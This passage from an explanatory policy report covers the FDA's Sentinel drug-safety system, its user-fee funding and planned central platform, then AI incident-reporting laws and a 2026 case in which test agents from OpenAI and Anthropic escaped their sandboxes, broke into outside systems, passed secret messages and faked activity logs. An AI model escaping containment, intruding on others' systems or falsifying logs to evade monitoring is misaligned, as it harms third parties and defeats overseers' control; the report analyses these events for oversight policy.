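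That answer is convincing for missing laboratory results, the most common problem, but less so for the 43 concerns in which codes could not identify a condition, because the Sentinel Operations Center expects that no improvement to the programme would help in many of them. The FDA will need to read patients' charts in those cases or keep relying on sponsors.

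## Who pays for Sentinel and who will hold its data

Drug companies pay part of Sentinel's cost. Every five years they negotiate with the FDA over how much they will pay and what the agency will do in return. The latest talks coincided with a plan to rebuild Sentinel so that the FDA would hold the health records itself instead of sending questions to insurers.

### How user fees reach Sentinel

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which Congress first passed in 1992, a company pays the FDA a fee when it applies to sell a drug and annual fees for products already approved. Before each five-year renewal, the FDA and the industry's two main trade groups, PhRMA and BIO, negotiate a total amount of money and a set of promises by the agency, known as the commitment letter. The promises are meant to ensure that the FDA uses the money to review drugs faster and regulate more openly,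 according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Congress must then pass a new law. The current one, PDUFA VII, expires on September 30, 2027, and PDUFA VIII would cover the next five years.

Fees are one of Sentinel's several funding sources. FDA's *Sentinel*, a notice about a planned contract, also lists appropriations from Congress, fees from makers of generic drugs and biosimilars, and funds from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

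The FDA has published the amounts for two projects under PDUFA VII, a $14 million set of trial runs for studying drugs in pregnancy and a $2.25 million project to develop "negative controls". Negative controls are outcomes that a drug cannot plausibly cause. For example, if patients on a new diabetes drug seem to have fewer injuries as passengers in car crashes than the comparison group, the two groups must differ in some way that the analysts failed to adjust for. The same difference could be distorting the results for heart attacks.

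PDUFA VII also gives Sentinel operating money each year, but the minutes of the latest talks don't include the amount. The companies' negotiators apparently did not know how Sentinel's costs were divided between fees and appropriations. In December 2025 they asked the FDA for that breakdown and its total spending on Sentinel for each year since 2018. The agency answered that past costs were a poor guide to future ones and referred them to contract documents it had not yet published.

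Sentinel's current operating contract is worth up to $31,654,145 over 18 months, or about $21 million a year, according to HigherGov (2026), which tracks federal contracts. This excludes the cost of the FDA's own staff.

### The talks

The FDA published minutes of eight meetings on drug safety between November 5, 2025, and January 28, 2026. Five FDA officials met five or six industry representatives, among them employees of Amgen and Johnson & Johnson. Johnson & Johnson makes ustekinumab, which Sentinel has studied, but the minutes don't mention it or any other individual drug.

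At the first meeting, the FDA asked the companies to keep paying for Sentinel at the existing level, with no money for expansion. A month later, it clarified that it would keep its annual operating money but give up the $16.25 million for the pregnancy and negative-control projects, which were due to finish by September 2027. It also wanted to spend some of the operating money on ten staff of its own, who would do analyses in place of contractors.

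The companies said they supported Sentinel but wanted more in return. On December 10 they proposed quarterly meetings about Sentinel, wider access for sponsors to its data and analyses, and more openness about sufficiency determinations, the findings on whether Sentinel's ARIA system can replace a study by the sponsor. AgencyIQ's *In new goals letter, FDA and industry offer a vision* notes that companies spend an enormous amount of time and money collecting data on their products after approval. The companies' negotiators also said that Congress had meant user fees to supplement appropriations, not replace them.

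A week later the FDA told them that parts of the proposal were not feasible, but the minutes don't record which ones. The agency did show how many epidemiologists, doctors and pharmacists the fees had paid for, although it had earlier declined to say which projects they worked on.

In January the companies also complained about the studies that the FDA orders when ARIA is insufficient. A company can spend months writing a full plan for such a study and then learn that the FDA won't accept the basic design. The companies wanted to send a short outline, called a concept brief, before the drug was approved. The FDA's centre for vaccines and other biologics already reviewed such outlines, and the FDA discussed extending the practice to its much larger drug centre. Two weeks later, the FDA and the companies agreed that briefs could improve the plans and expose unacceptable ones sooner. On January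 28 they settled the wording on concept briefs and agreed in principle on the money.

In April the FDA (2026) described the agreement to patient and consumer groups.

| What the companies asked for | What the FDA described in April |
|---|---|
| Quarterly meetings on Sentinel | Two technical meetings a year, on plans and progress for the new version of Sentinel |
| More openness about sufficiency determinations | Not mentioned |
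| Wider sponsor access to data and analyses | Not mentioned |
| Sentinel's spending by source | More financial transparency for the fee programme as a whole |
| Early review of study outlines | New ways for sponsors to propose studies before approval |

The FDA seems to have given up little on the main points. It got continued funding, and the companies got half the meetings they had asked for. The agency's description was short, though, and may have left out smaller concessions.

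### The proposed commitment letter

The FDA released the proposed letter on August 13, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) summarises the drug-safety part, which is about two pages long. The FDA would support the new version of Sentinel by continuing to invest in data infrastructure, processes, tools and training for its reviewers. It would also keep an existing target for responding to companies' plans to evaluate special safety programmes, such as the former one for clozapine. The FDA said in April that the annual reports on Sentinel would become simpler.

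These are promises to maintain a system, and the summary includes no target for how many safety questions Sentinel should answer. That is a weakness, given that ARIA has replaced so few sponsors' studies. But a target for sufficiency determinations could do harm if it led FDA staff to call ARIA sufficient when its data were too poor.

The fee programme as a whole would start from a smaller base. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports a net cut of $48.3 million, which is about $56 million in administrative savings minus about $7.8 million for additional staff positions. The FDA told the consumer groups that Sentinel would be among its hiring priorities. It would also set aside enough money to return the programme's staffing to its fiscal year 2025 level.

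*PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that PhRMA and BIO support the agreement. The FDA held a public meeting on it on September 16 and accepted written comments until October 16. The agency now has to consider the comments and send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. If Congress does not pass a new law by the end of September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees.

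### Sentinel 3.0

In November 2025 the FDA told the companies that for the next version, Sentinel 3.0, it planned to put all the data on one central platform instead of leaving them with insurers and health systems. FDA staff would analyse the data there directly.

The agency has changed its mind several times about how to buy the data. An early plan, in FDA's *REQUEST FOR INFORMATION*, divided the work into ten kinds of task, including insurance claims, disease registries and linked records of mothers and infants. Several suppliers could have competed for each. In May 2025 the agency asked for comments on a "data hub", in FDA's *RFI SENTINEL 3.0* (2025). By March 2026 it expected to sign three contracts, which FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026) describes:

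1. A data broker would buy or license records from insurers and other suppliers, remove patients' identities and provide the records to the FDA.
2. A contractor would run the central platform, which the government would own.
3. Another supplier would help with complicated studies.

The broker would be a single company with full legal responsibility for all the data, including data from its suppliers. The FDA told potential bidders to assume that they would deliver data to an "existing Government platform", so the platform already exists in some form. Three days after this notice, the agency published *DRAFT REQUEST FOR PROPOSAL_SENTINEL 3.0_TIERS 1-6* (2026), which covers the broker's work. Both documents were market research and could not lead to a contract.

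To keep the old system running in the meantime, the FDA announced in January 2026 that it would give Harvard Pilgrim, which has run Sentinel since the pilot, a "bridge" contract without competition. FDA's *Intent to Award Sole Source Contract* (2026) lists ARIA and the linked medical records among the services the contract covers. The contract began on March 29, 2026, for an initial six months, and the FDA can extend it to September 28, 2027. As of March 30, 2026, when HigherGov last updated its record, the agency had committed $10.5 million of the $31.7 million.

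The FDA does not appear to have awarded any of the three new contracts. In early November 2026, its notice for the data platform still had no bidding documents or named contracting officer, and still described a contract with several winners, as in the earlier plan. The bridge contract can run until two days before PDUFA VII ends, at the latest. Another bridge contract seems quite likely, because by then the FDA needs to choose a broker, the broker needs to obtain records on at least 100 million people to meet Congress's requirement, and someone needs to check that the new platform produces the same results as the old network.

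### What a central platform would change

A central platform would remove some obstacles. At present, if an FDA analyst sees a strange result and wants to divide patients by kidney disease, the operations centre has to write a new query and every partner has to run it. With direct access, the analyst could divide the patients that afternoon.

Keeping all the records in one place would also save data that the network now has to discard, as it did with data from nearly half of the partners in the latest semaglutide query. Analysts could fit one propensity model to everybody and keep the small partners' patients, while still accounting for differences between insurers. If the broker could also match the same person across two insurers' files before removing the names, the FDA could follow people who change insurer. This could matter a lot for detecting cancer and other harms that take years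 to appear.

Other delays would remain, because insurers would still need months to settle their bills and the FDA would still have to wait for enough people to take a new drug. Some of the delay can also be reduced without moving the data. In the December 4 talks, the FDA listed shorter data lags among the achievements of BEST, its companion system for vaccines and other biologics. The FDA's *Intent to Award a Sole Source Contract* (2026) describes BEST as a distributed network with multiple data partners, as Sentinel is now.

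The main cost is to privacy. A thief who breaks into one insurer's computers today gets that insurer's records, but a thief who broke into the central platform could get everyone's. Removing names helps less than one might expect, because a medical history can identify a person by itself. Suppose the platform holds 100 million people, spread evenly over 80 birth years, two sexes and 900 areas. The number of people who share all three is

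100,000,000 ÷ (80 × 2 × 900) ≈ 694

If one in 1,000 of them had a hip replaced in a given month, you would expect fewer than one person to match on all four facts. A neighbour who knew your age and remembered your operation could then probably pick out your record and read about your depression or your abortion. The FDA could make dates and places less precise to prevent this, but analysts need fairly exact timing. TreeScan's false alarm about risankizumab, for instance, depended on a cluster of diagnoses spanning only three days.

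The FDA would also depend on one broker instead of many organisations. If an insurer leaves the present network, the FDA loses only the data on that insurer's patients, whereas a broker that went bankrupt, raised its price or lost a large supplier could interrupt most of the system. The FDA has already experienced some of this dependence with Harvard Pilgrim, when it justified the bridge contract by saying that no other company could do the work. Owning the platform should make it easier to replace the contractor that runs it, but replacing the broker would mean licensing the data again.

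A broker may also have divided loyalties. Companies that sell health data often sell it to drug manufacturers, which use it for marketing and research. If the broker earned much more from manufacturers than from the FDA, it might not want to upset them. It could favor them when choosing which suppliers to sign up and which problems to fix first, though nothing suggests that it would falsify records. The FDA could reduce this risk by making bidders disclose which manufacturers they sell to and by auditing the data against the original records.

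The expertise the FDA would lose is harder to measure. Staff at an insurer know, for example, that a hospital group changed its billing codes, or that the insurer stopped covering a drug when an FDA analyst would see only a sudden drop in prescriptions. Partners can also retrieve medical charts when a diagnosis code is not reliable enough, as with the brain infection PML. The FDA's early plan asked suppliers of insurance claims for access to charts when needed. Under a broker, someone would have to be able to trace a nameless record back to a patient and a hospital, and the hospital would have to cooperate.

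Ten new FDA employees could not replace all of this. HigherGov roughly estimates that 113 full-time staff work on the bridge contract, and the FDA is already short of people. The agency could still buy help under the third contract, which the March draft calls "Studies-As-A-Service". But if contractors did most of the difficult studies, the FDA would gain direct access to the data without much more control over the analysis.

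A central platform makes the most sense for routine questions, such as how many patients take a drug or how often they go to hospital. The present network is probably better for questions that need patient charts or local knowledge. The FDA could keep some partners available for chart reviews after moving to a central platform.

### Does industry money compromise Sentinel?

Critics of user fees argue that an agency cannot be independent of companies that pay for its work. How far this applies to Sentinel depends on whether paying for the system also lets companies choose which drugs it studies or see the results before anyone else.

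An individual company has very little financial power over Sentinel. The law requires it to pay its fees even when the FDA is studying its drug. The fees also go into a common fund, so no company pays for the study of its own product the way GSK paid for Duke University's re-examination of the rosiglitazone trial.

The industry as a whole has more power, because the FDA needs a new agreement every five years. Some evidence suggests that it has influenced research methods. According to the November 20 minutes, the negative-control projects came out of industry requests for methods that could support claims about a drug's effectiveness as well as its safety. The FDA and industry chose this approach from several proposals during the previous talks. The companies' influence was probably benign in this case, since better checks for confounding help everyone, but they did help decide how $2.25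 million of Sentinel's money would be used.

It is harder to tell whether dependence on fees made the FDA less ambitious. The agency asked for no expansion at the first meeting, before the companies had made any demands. It may have expected them to refuse, or had other reasons, such as the cost of moving to Sentinel 3.0. The minutes can't settle this, because they are summaries that the FDA published after negotiating with the companies, and those for January 28 describe the final agreement in a single sentence.

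Congress could follow the Institute of Medicine's 2006 advice and pay for all of Sentinel from general taxes. This would cost little, because the operating contract is only about $21 million a year and taxpayers already cover part of Sentinel's budget. A good practical argument for the fees is that they give Sentinel five years of fairly predictable money, whereas Congress decides on appropriations every year. Congress would therefore have to be willing to protect the tax money from annual cuts.

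The evidence suggests that the companies don't control what the FDA studies. The agency's scientists decide which drugs to study, and the minutes contain no request from the companies to stop, start or change a study. The new meetings are supposed to cover the system's plans and progress. The companies' main demand is that ARIA replace more sponsors' studies. If the agency could do that with good data, it would even become less dependent on manufacturers.

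Sentinel might meet the demand with bad data. A poor study can easily miss a real difference between two drugs, and the manufacturer can then advertise a reassuring result from the government. The companies' interest in sufficiency determinations is therefore a reason for the FDA to publish them in full, with its reasoning, rather than share them only with sponsors.

Sponsors have some privileged access to information about Sentinel's work. PDUFA VI, the agreement before the current one, provided for keeping them informed of Sentinel work that affects their products, according to Citeline's *2020 Vision For FDA's Sentinel*. There is a fair case for this, because a company knows its product well and might notice that the analysts had left out the code for one package size. But early notice also gives the company time to prepare a public defence or start a rival study. It doesn't let the company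 block publication, and the FDA publishes the results of ARIA analyses whether or not they suit the sponsor.

### Access for independent researchers

Sponsors can also run their own studies. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* describes IMEDS, which lets sponsors query part of the Sentinel network in much the same way as the FDA does. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the agency's work, runs the programme. For the general public, the document mostly lists published reports, training videos, a contact form and free software for people who have their own data.

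At a meeting in January 2026, consumer groups asked for public access to Sentinel data so that independent researchers could verify the agency's results, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). Some participants were disappointed that Sentinel had led to so little action, and questioned whether it was worth its cost compared with other ways of monitoring drugs. The FDA answered that its agreements with data partners allow only the agency to access the data, but that outsiders can apply separately for much of the underlying Medicare and Medicaid data.

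The answer is reasonable but incomplete. The FDA cannot hand over records it doesn't hold, and few patients would want their insurer's files open to anyone who asked. Medicare data are also good enough for serious work, as Graham's studies of rosiglitazone and dabigatran showed. But they cover mainly people over 65, so they are little help in checking a Sentinel study of acne treatments in teenagers, for example.

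In April, several participants from the groups objected that the new twice-yearly meetings would be only for the FDA and the industry, even though the drugs under discussion are already on the market. They said Sentinel's existing public meetings gave them little chance to ask substantive questions, such as about drug use in pregnancy. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII* similarly reports that the FDA and the companies develop the commitment letter largely in private.

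The public meeting in September did little to correct this. According to the agenda, FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026), one FDA official and two industry representatives had 15 minutes to present the drug-safety proposals. Later, 22 outside speakers shared 75 minutes to comment on the entire agreement, less than three and a half minutes each. A few also represented companies or trade groups.

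The companies have a legitimate reason to discuss technical changes with the FDA, because they may have to use the same methods in studies that the agency orders, but that doesn't explain why independent epidemiologists should be excluded from these discussions. Including them would cost almost nothing and would not expose any patient's records.

Sentinel 3.0 could make fuller access possible. With the data on a government platform, the FDA could let approved researchers rerun its analyses in a secure environment without copying any records. Sentinel's Innovation Center has tried a similar arrangement with outside investigators who were developing methods, and the FDA called the pilots successful. But when the companies asked about their own access to Sentinel 3.0, the agency replied that it would depend on the data use agreements, and the same will presumably apply to independent researchers.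 If the FDA wants them to check its work, it needs to secure their access when it negotiates with the broker, because buying it later would probably cost more.

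## AI incident reports: who must report what, and to whom

Governments have begun to require reports from AI developers, as US law already does from drug manufacturers. An AI incident report describes a harm or dangerous event involving an AI system, and is sent to an authority or entered in a public database. The new requirements cover far fewer events than the drug rules do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. State officials said California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to tell them about its case.

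### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
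2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
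4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has been harmed. The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

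New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same four definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). This difference may matter more than the length of the deadline, because a developer in California could investigate a strong suspicion for weeks before its 15 days began.

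The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Article 55 requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for most other harm.

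Suppose a man asks a model whether he can safely combine two medicines, gets a wrong answer and dies. The EU definition could cover his death. The American laws probably wouldn't, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer. A drug company that learned someone had died after taking its product would have to report the death even if it was sure the drug was not to blame.

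| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
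| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2028 | No routine publication of reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly sales |

The state penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, any developer of a frontier model must report incidents, so smaller developers have the same duty but face no fine under the act if they don't report. Even for the smallest of the large developers, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of revenue. The FDA, by contrast, can withdraw a drug's approval, but that is too drastic a response to most late reports.

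### Reports from the public and from staff

California and New York both let anyone report a critical safety incident. Cal OES must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, and New York's law makes the same distinction. Either state's office could therefore legally leave every public report unread. Making review of public reports optional is a poor choice if AI reports resemble drug reports, because reports that patients and health workers sent directly to the FDA were much more complete than those from manufacturers.

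California also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a serious catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on any investigation. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The New York act has no section on whistleblowers, though an employee could presumably report as a member of the public. In the EU, general whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has its own channel for reporting them.

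### No official count yet

Nobody outside government knows how many reports California has received. Cal OES invites confidential submissions on its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the page gives no count. The state's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first yearly summary as due on January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

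The first summary may not settle her question. A count of zero could mean that no incidents happened, that developers missed some, or that they decided the definitions didn't apply. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, which CalMatters (2025) listed as one way the act stops short of full transparency. To check how often drug companies reported late, researchers needed the dates on individual reports, which the FDA releases. Nobody outside the government could do the same check on AI developers using yearly totals.

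### Public databases

Outside organizations keep their own records of AI incidents. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a news story or other published account, and its editors group accounts of the same event. The database held roughly a thousand incidents by early 2025. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. An AI model writes the summaries, and each entry explains why the event counts as an incident (actual harm) or a hazard (potential harm).

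Neither is a good guide to how often AI systems cause harm, because both mostly contain what journalists chose to cover. A famous chatbot's mistake may appear in the news many times while a failure in a hospital's scheduling software goes unmentioned. Publicity distorts drug reports too, but a patient can report a reaction to the FDA even if no newspaper would cover it.

Counting incidents in the OECD's monitor is also difficult because the same breaches can appear in more than one entry. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated July 30, covers unauthorised access to three organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated September 1, covers the same breaches with later details. The monitor therefore has two entries for what Anthropic counts as three incidents, which happened in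 six test runs. A trend based on the number of entries would partly reflect how the software groups news stories.

Both entries in this case also depend on the developer, because two of the three organisations did not know about the breaches until Anthropic told them. The databases depend less on developers when a user, a court or a journalist discovers the harm.

### The agents that left their test environments

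OpenAI and Anthropic test how well their models can hack, so that they know how dangerous a model is before releasing it. In 2026, some of these tests went outside the closed environments that were supposed to contain them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the Anthropic breaches takes place |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and staff let the test continue |
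| July 16 | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic reviews its own tests and finds three breaches |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies the three organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August 10 | A California official tells a hearing that the OpenAI breach was not reportable |
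| October | The EU's AI Office asks both companies for information |

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion. The company could not tell whose models were responsible, and OpenAI took several days to connect the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had also discovered the unusual activity, and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the companies made contact.

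Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June 27 alert, which came 24 days before OpenAI's announcement. The company has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The staff on call in June may not have realised that agents would later enter another company's systems. But if the reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, the developer has little reason to treat an ambiguous alert as an incident.

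Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the breaches. The two organisations it had reached by the time of publication had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third.

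Anthropic gave notice quickly once it found the breaches, but the first one had happened about three months earlier. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using, had known that the models could reach the internet. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped, because the 72 hours would have started only when Anthropic found the breaches in late July. Both state laws require large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but neither specifies how often they must check their records.

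Publicity prompted more reports here, as it can with drugs, and these described real breaches that nobody had reported before. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta also disclosed a similar breakout within days. Other developers may have had no breakouts, or may not have disclosed them.

The first disclosures were also incomplete. A week after its announcement, OpenAI said that its agents had entered four accounts on other services during the same incident and a few more in other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. Its technical report in August added a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Mission Local reports that Reuters then linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

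### Whether OpenAI had to report

At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The first three definitions clearly did not apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth is less clear. The law expressly excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. In late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, the nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. Under the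 current law, the developer is the first to judge whether it also showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Cal OES did not change its view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, but an incident in which agents escape a developer's control and attack another company is not routine.

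An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies about the matter, KQED reports. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood investigate, but they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Duke University's independent re-examination of GSK's rosiglitazone trial had similar limits.

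### What regulators then asked

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach. Members of Congress demanded records from the company, but Mission Local reported that they had little success.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the office also wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations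 in the EU.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its legal position is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these cases. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

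If the exemption applies, the EU won't require companies to report harm that occurs before release, even though it defines serious incidents broadly. Drug law, by contrast, also requires companies to report serious problems during trials of unapproved drugs.

### The four questions

| | Report of a suspected side effect | AI incident report under the state laws | The 2026 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
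| Who notices the harm? | Mostly patients and doctors | Probably the developer in most cases | Hugging Face and OpenAI in one case, Anthropic in the others |
| Who gathers the record? | Usually the manufacturer | The developer | The developers, and Hugging Face for its own systems |
| Who analyses it? | The FDA | A state office | The developers, then METR and Redwood within agreed limits |
| Who pays, or can compel? | Manufacturers must report and investigate | Attorneys general can sue large developers, which also pay for New York's office | The developers chose to disclose, and the AI Office then demanded more |

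The biggest difference between drug and AI incident reporting is whether whoever notices the harm can identify the product. A patient with jaundice can tell the FDA which pills she takes, but Hugging Face did not know whose AI agent had attacked it. Outsiders can therefore report an attack by an AI agent promptly, but they still need the developer to identify the model.

Harm to ordinary users is more like harm from drugs, because someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot usually knows which chatbot gave it and may have a copy of the conversation. Reports from outsiders would be most useful in these cases, but the state laws use them least here because such cases rarely meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

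New York's law requires large developers to cover the new office's costs in proportionate shares, much like the user fees that drug companies pay to the FDA. But the law imposes this charge and developers don't negotiate it, so they should have less influence over the office than drug companies have over the FDA.

### Proposals for a wider duty

On August 3 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier California safety bill, called for strengthening SB 53, The Next Web reports. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information would count as a serious incident.

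OpenAI's proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and the proposal's monitoring duty addresses the problem that developers can't report incidents they haven't looked for. But it would leave out many near misses. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The proposed rule would not require a report of this incident if it put no outside organisation's security at risk. This would be like waiting for a drug to cause liver failure instead of looking for the milder injuries that precede it.

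Others want outsiders to check developers' records. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, says his earlier one, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The bill would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A yearly audit might not have caught the breaches any sooner, but an auditor could have checked whether the test environments were really closed. Congressman Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he had no regrets and that regulation should be federal. Both state laws let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

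A scheme that followed drug reporting more closely would require developers to report every serious harm they heard about, whether or not they thought the model had caused it. Developers would report less serious harms in periodic summaries, users could report directly to the regulator, and the regulator would publish reports with names removed.

Developers can object that each report gives evidence to people who might sue them. The drug rules deal with part of this by letting a company report an event while denying that its product was responsible. New York's law similarly creates no private right to sue over violations and lets developers argue that someone else caused the harm. But disclosure can still be expensive. Suppose it costs a developer C in investigations, lawsuits and lost business. If the developer hides the incident and gets caught, it pays C plus a penalty P. Hiding is then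 the cheaper choice on average unless the chance of getting caught is higher than

C / (C + P)

If C is $50 million and P is California's maximum of $1 million, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%. For a company with yearly sales of $10 billion, the EU's maximum penalty of $300 million would lower it to 50/350, or about 14%. Fear of liability is therefore a good argument for larger penalties for failing to report, or for some legal protection for prompt reports. It is a weak argument for leaving disclosure voluntary, because then only the companies that report face investigations.

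The need for secrecy is a more serious concern. California's legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law because their contents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A report that explained how an agent got into a company's systems could help the next attacker. But regulators can publish the date, the type of harm, the developer and how the incident was discovered without revealing the method. Anthropic published all of these within a week of finding its breaches, while withholding most of the transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Delaying publication briefly would give the victims time to fix their systems.

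Regulators could also receive more trivial reports than they can handle. The FDA already lacks the staff to follow up every report on drugs. If an AI product had 100 million users and one in 10,000 reported a harm each year, regulators would receive 10,000 reports a year about that product alone. This is a reason to sort reports by seriousness, as the FDA does, and to expect little from a state office with a few employees. It is a weak objection to requiring reports when agents break into other organisations' systems, because Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs would have produced only three such reports.

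## What an AI counterpart to Sentinel would need

AI incident reports, like reports of drug side effects, don't show how many people used the product, so they can't be used alone to calculate how often harm occurs. Sentinel can supply the number of users for drugs because it has six things, most of which are still missing for AI.

| What Sentinel relies on | What exists for AI |
|---|---|
| A record of who took the drug | Developers' logs, plus scattered mentions in medical notes and histories that some users donate |
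| A separate record of harm | Good records of illness and death, much poorer ones of fraud and cyberattacks |
| Shared codes for drugs and diagnoses | Codes for illnesses, but no standard way to record chatbot use |
| A comparison group | Hard to find, because many people use chatbots and few records show who doesn't |
| A legal mandate | No equivalent of the 2007 law, though EU law gives some researchers a right to data |
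| An operator other than the manufacturer | Universities and hospitals, working on one study at a time |

The first two rows are the hardest to fix because different organisations hold the two records. An insurer pays for a patient's pills and hospital stays, so its files link the two. OpenAI knows who talks to ChatGPT for five hours a night, and a hospital knows who has arrived with delusions, but neither has the other's records. If each sent only its totals to a research centre, the centre couldn't tell whether the heavy users and the patients were the same people, so someone would first have to match the records person by person.

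### Health records

Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that data from health providers are probably the best source of representative evidence on harm from chatbots. Researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have tried using such data.

The Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 38 patients in whom chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness, most often by strengthening delusions. The study had no external funding and needed nothing from a developer.

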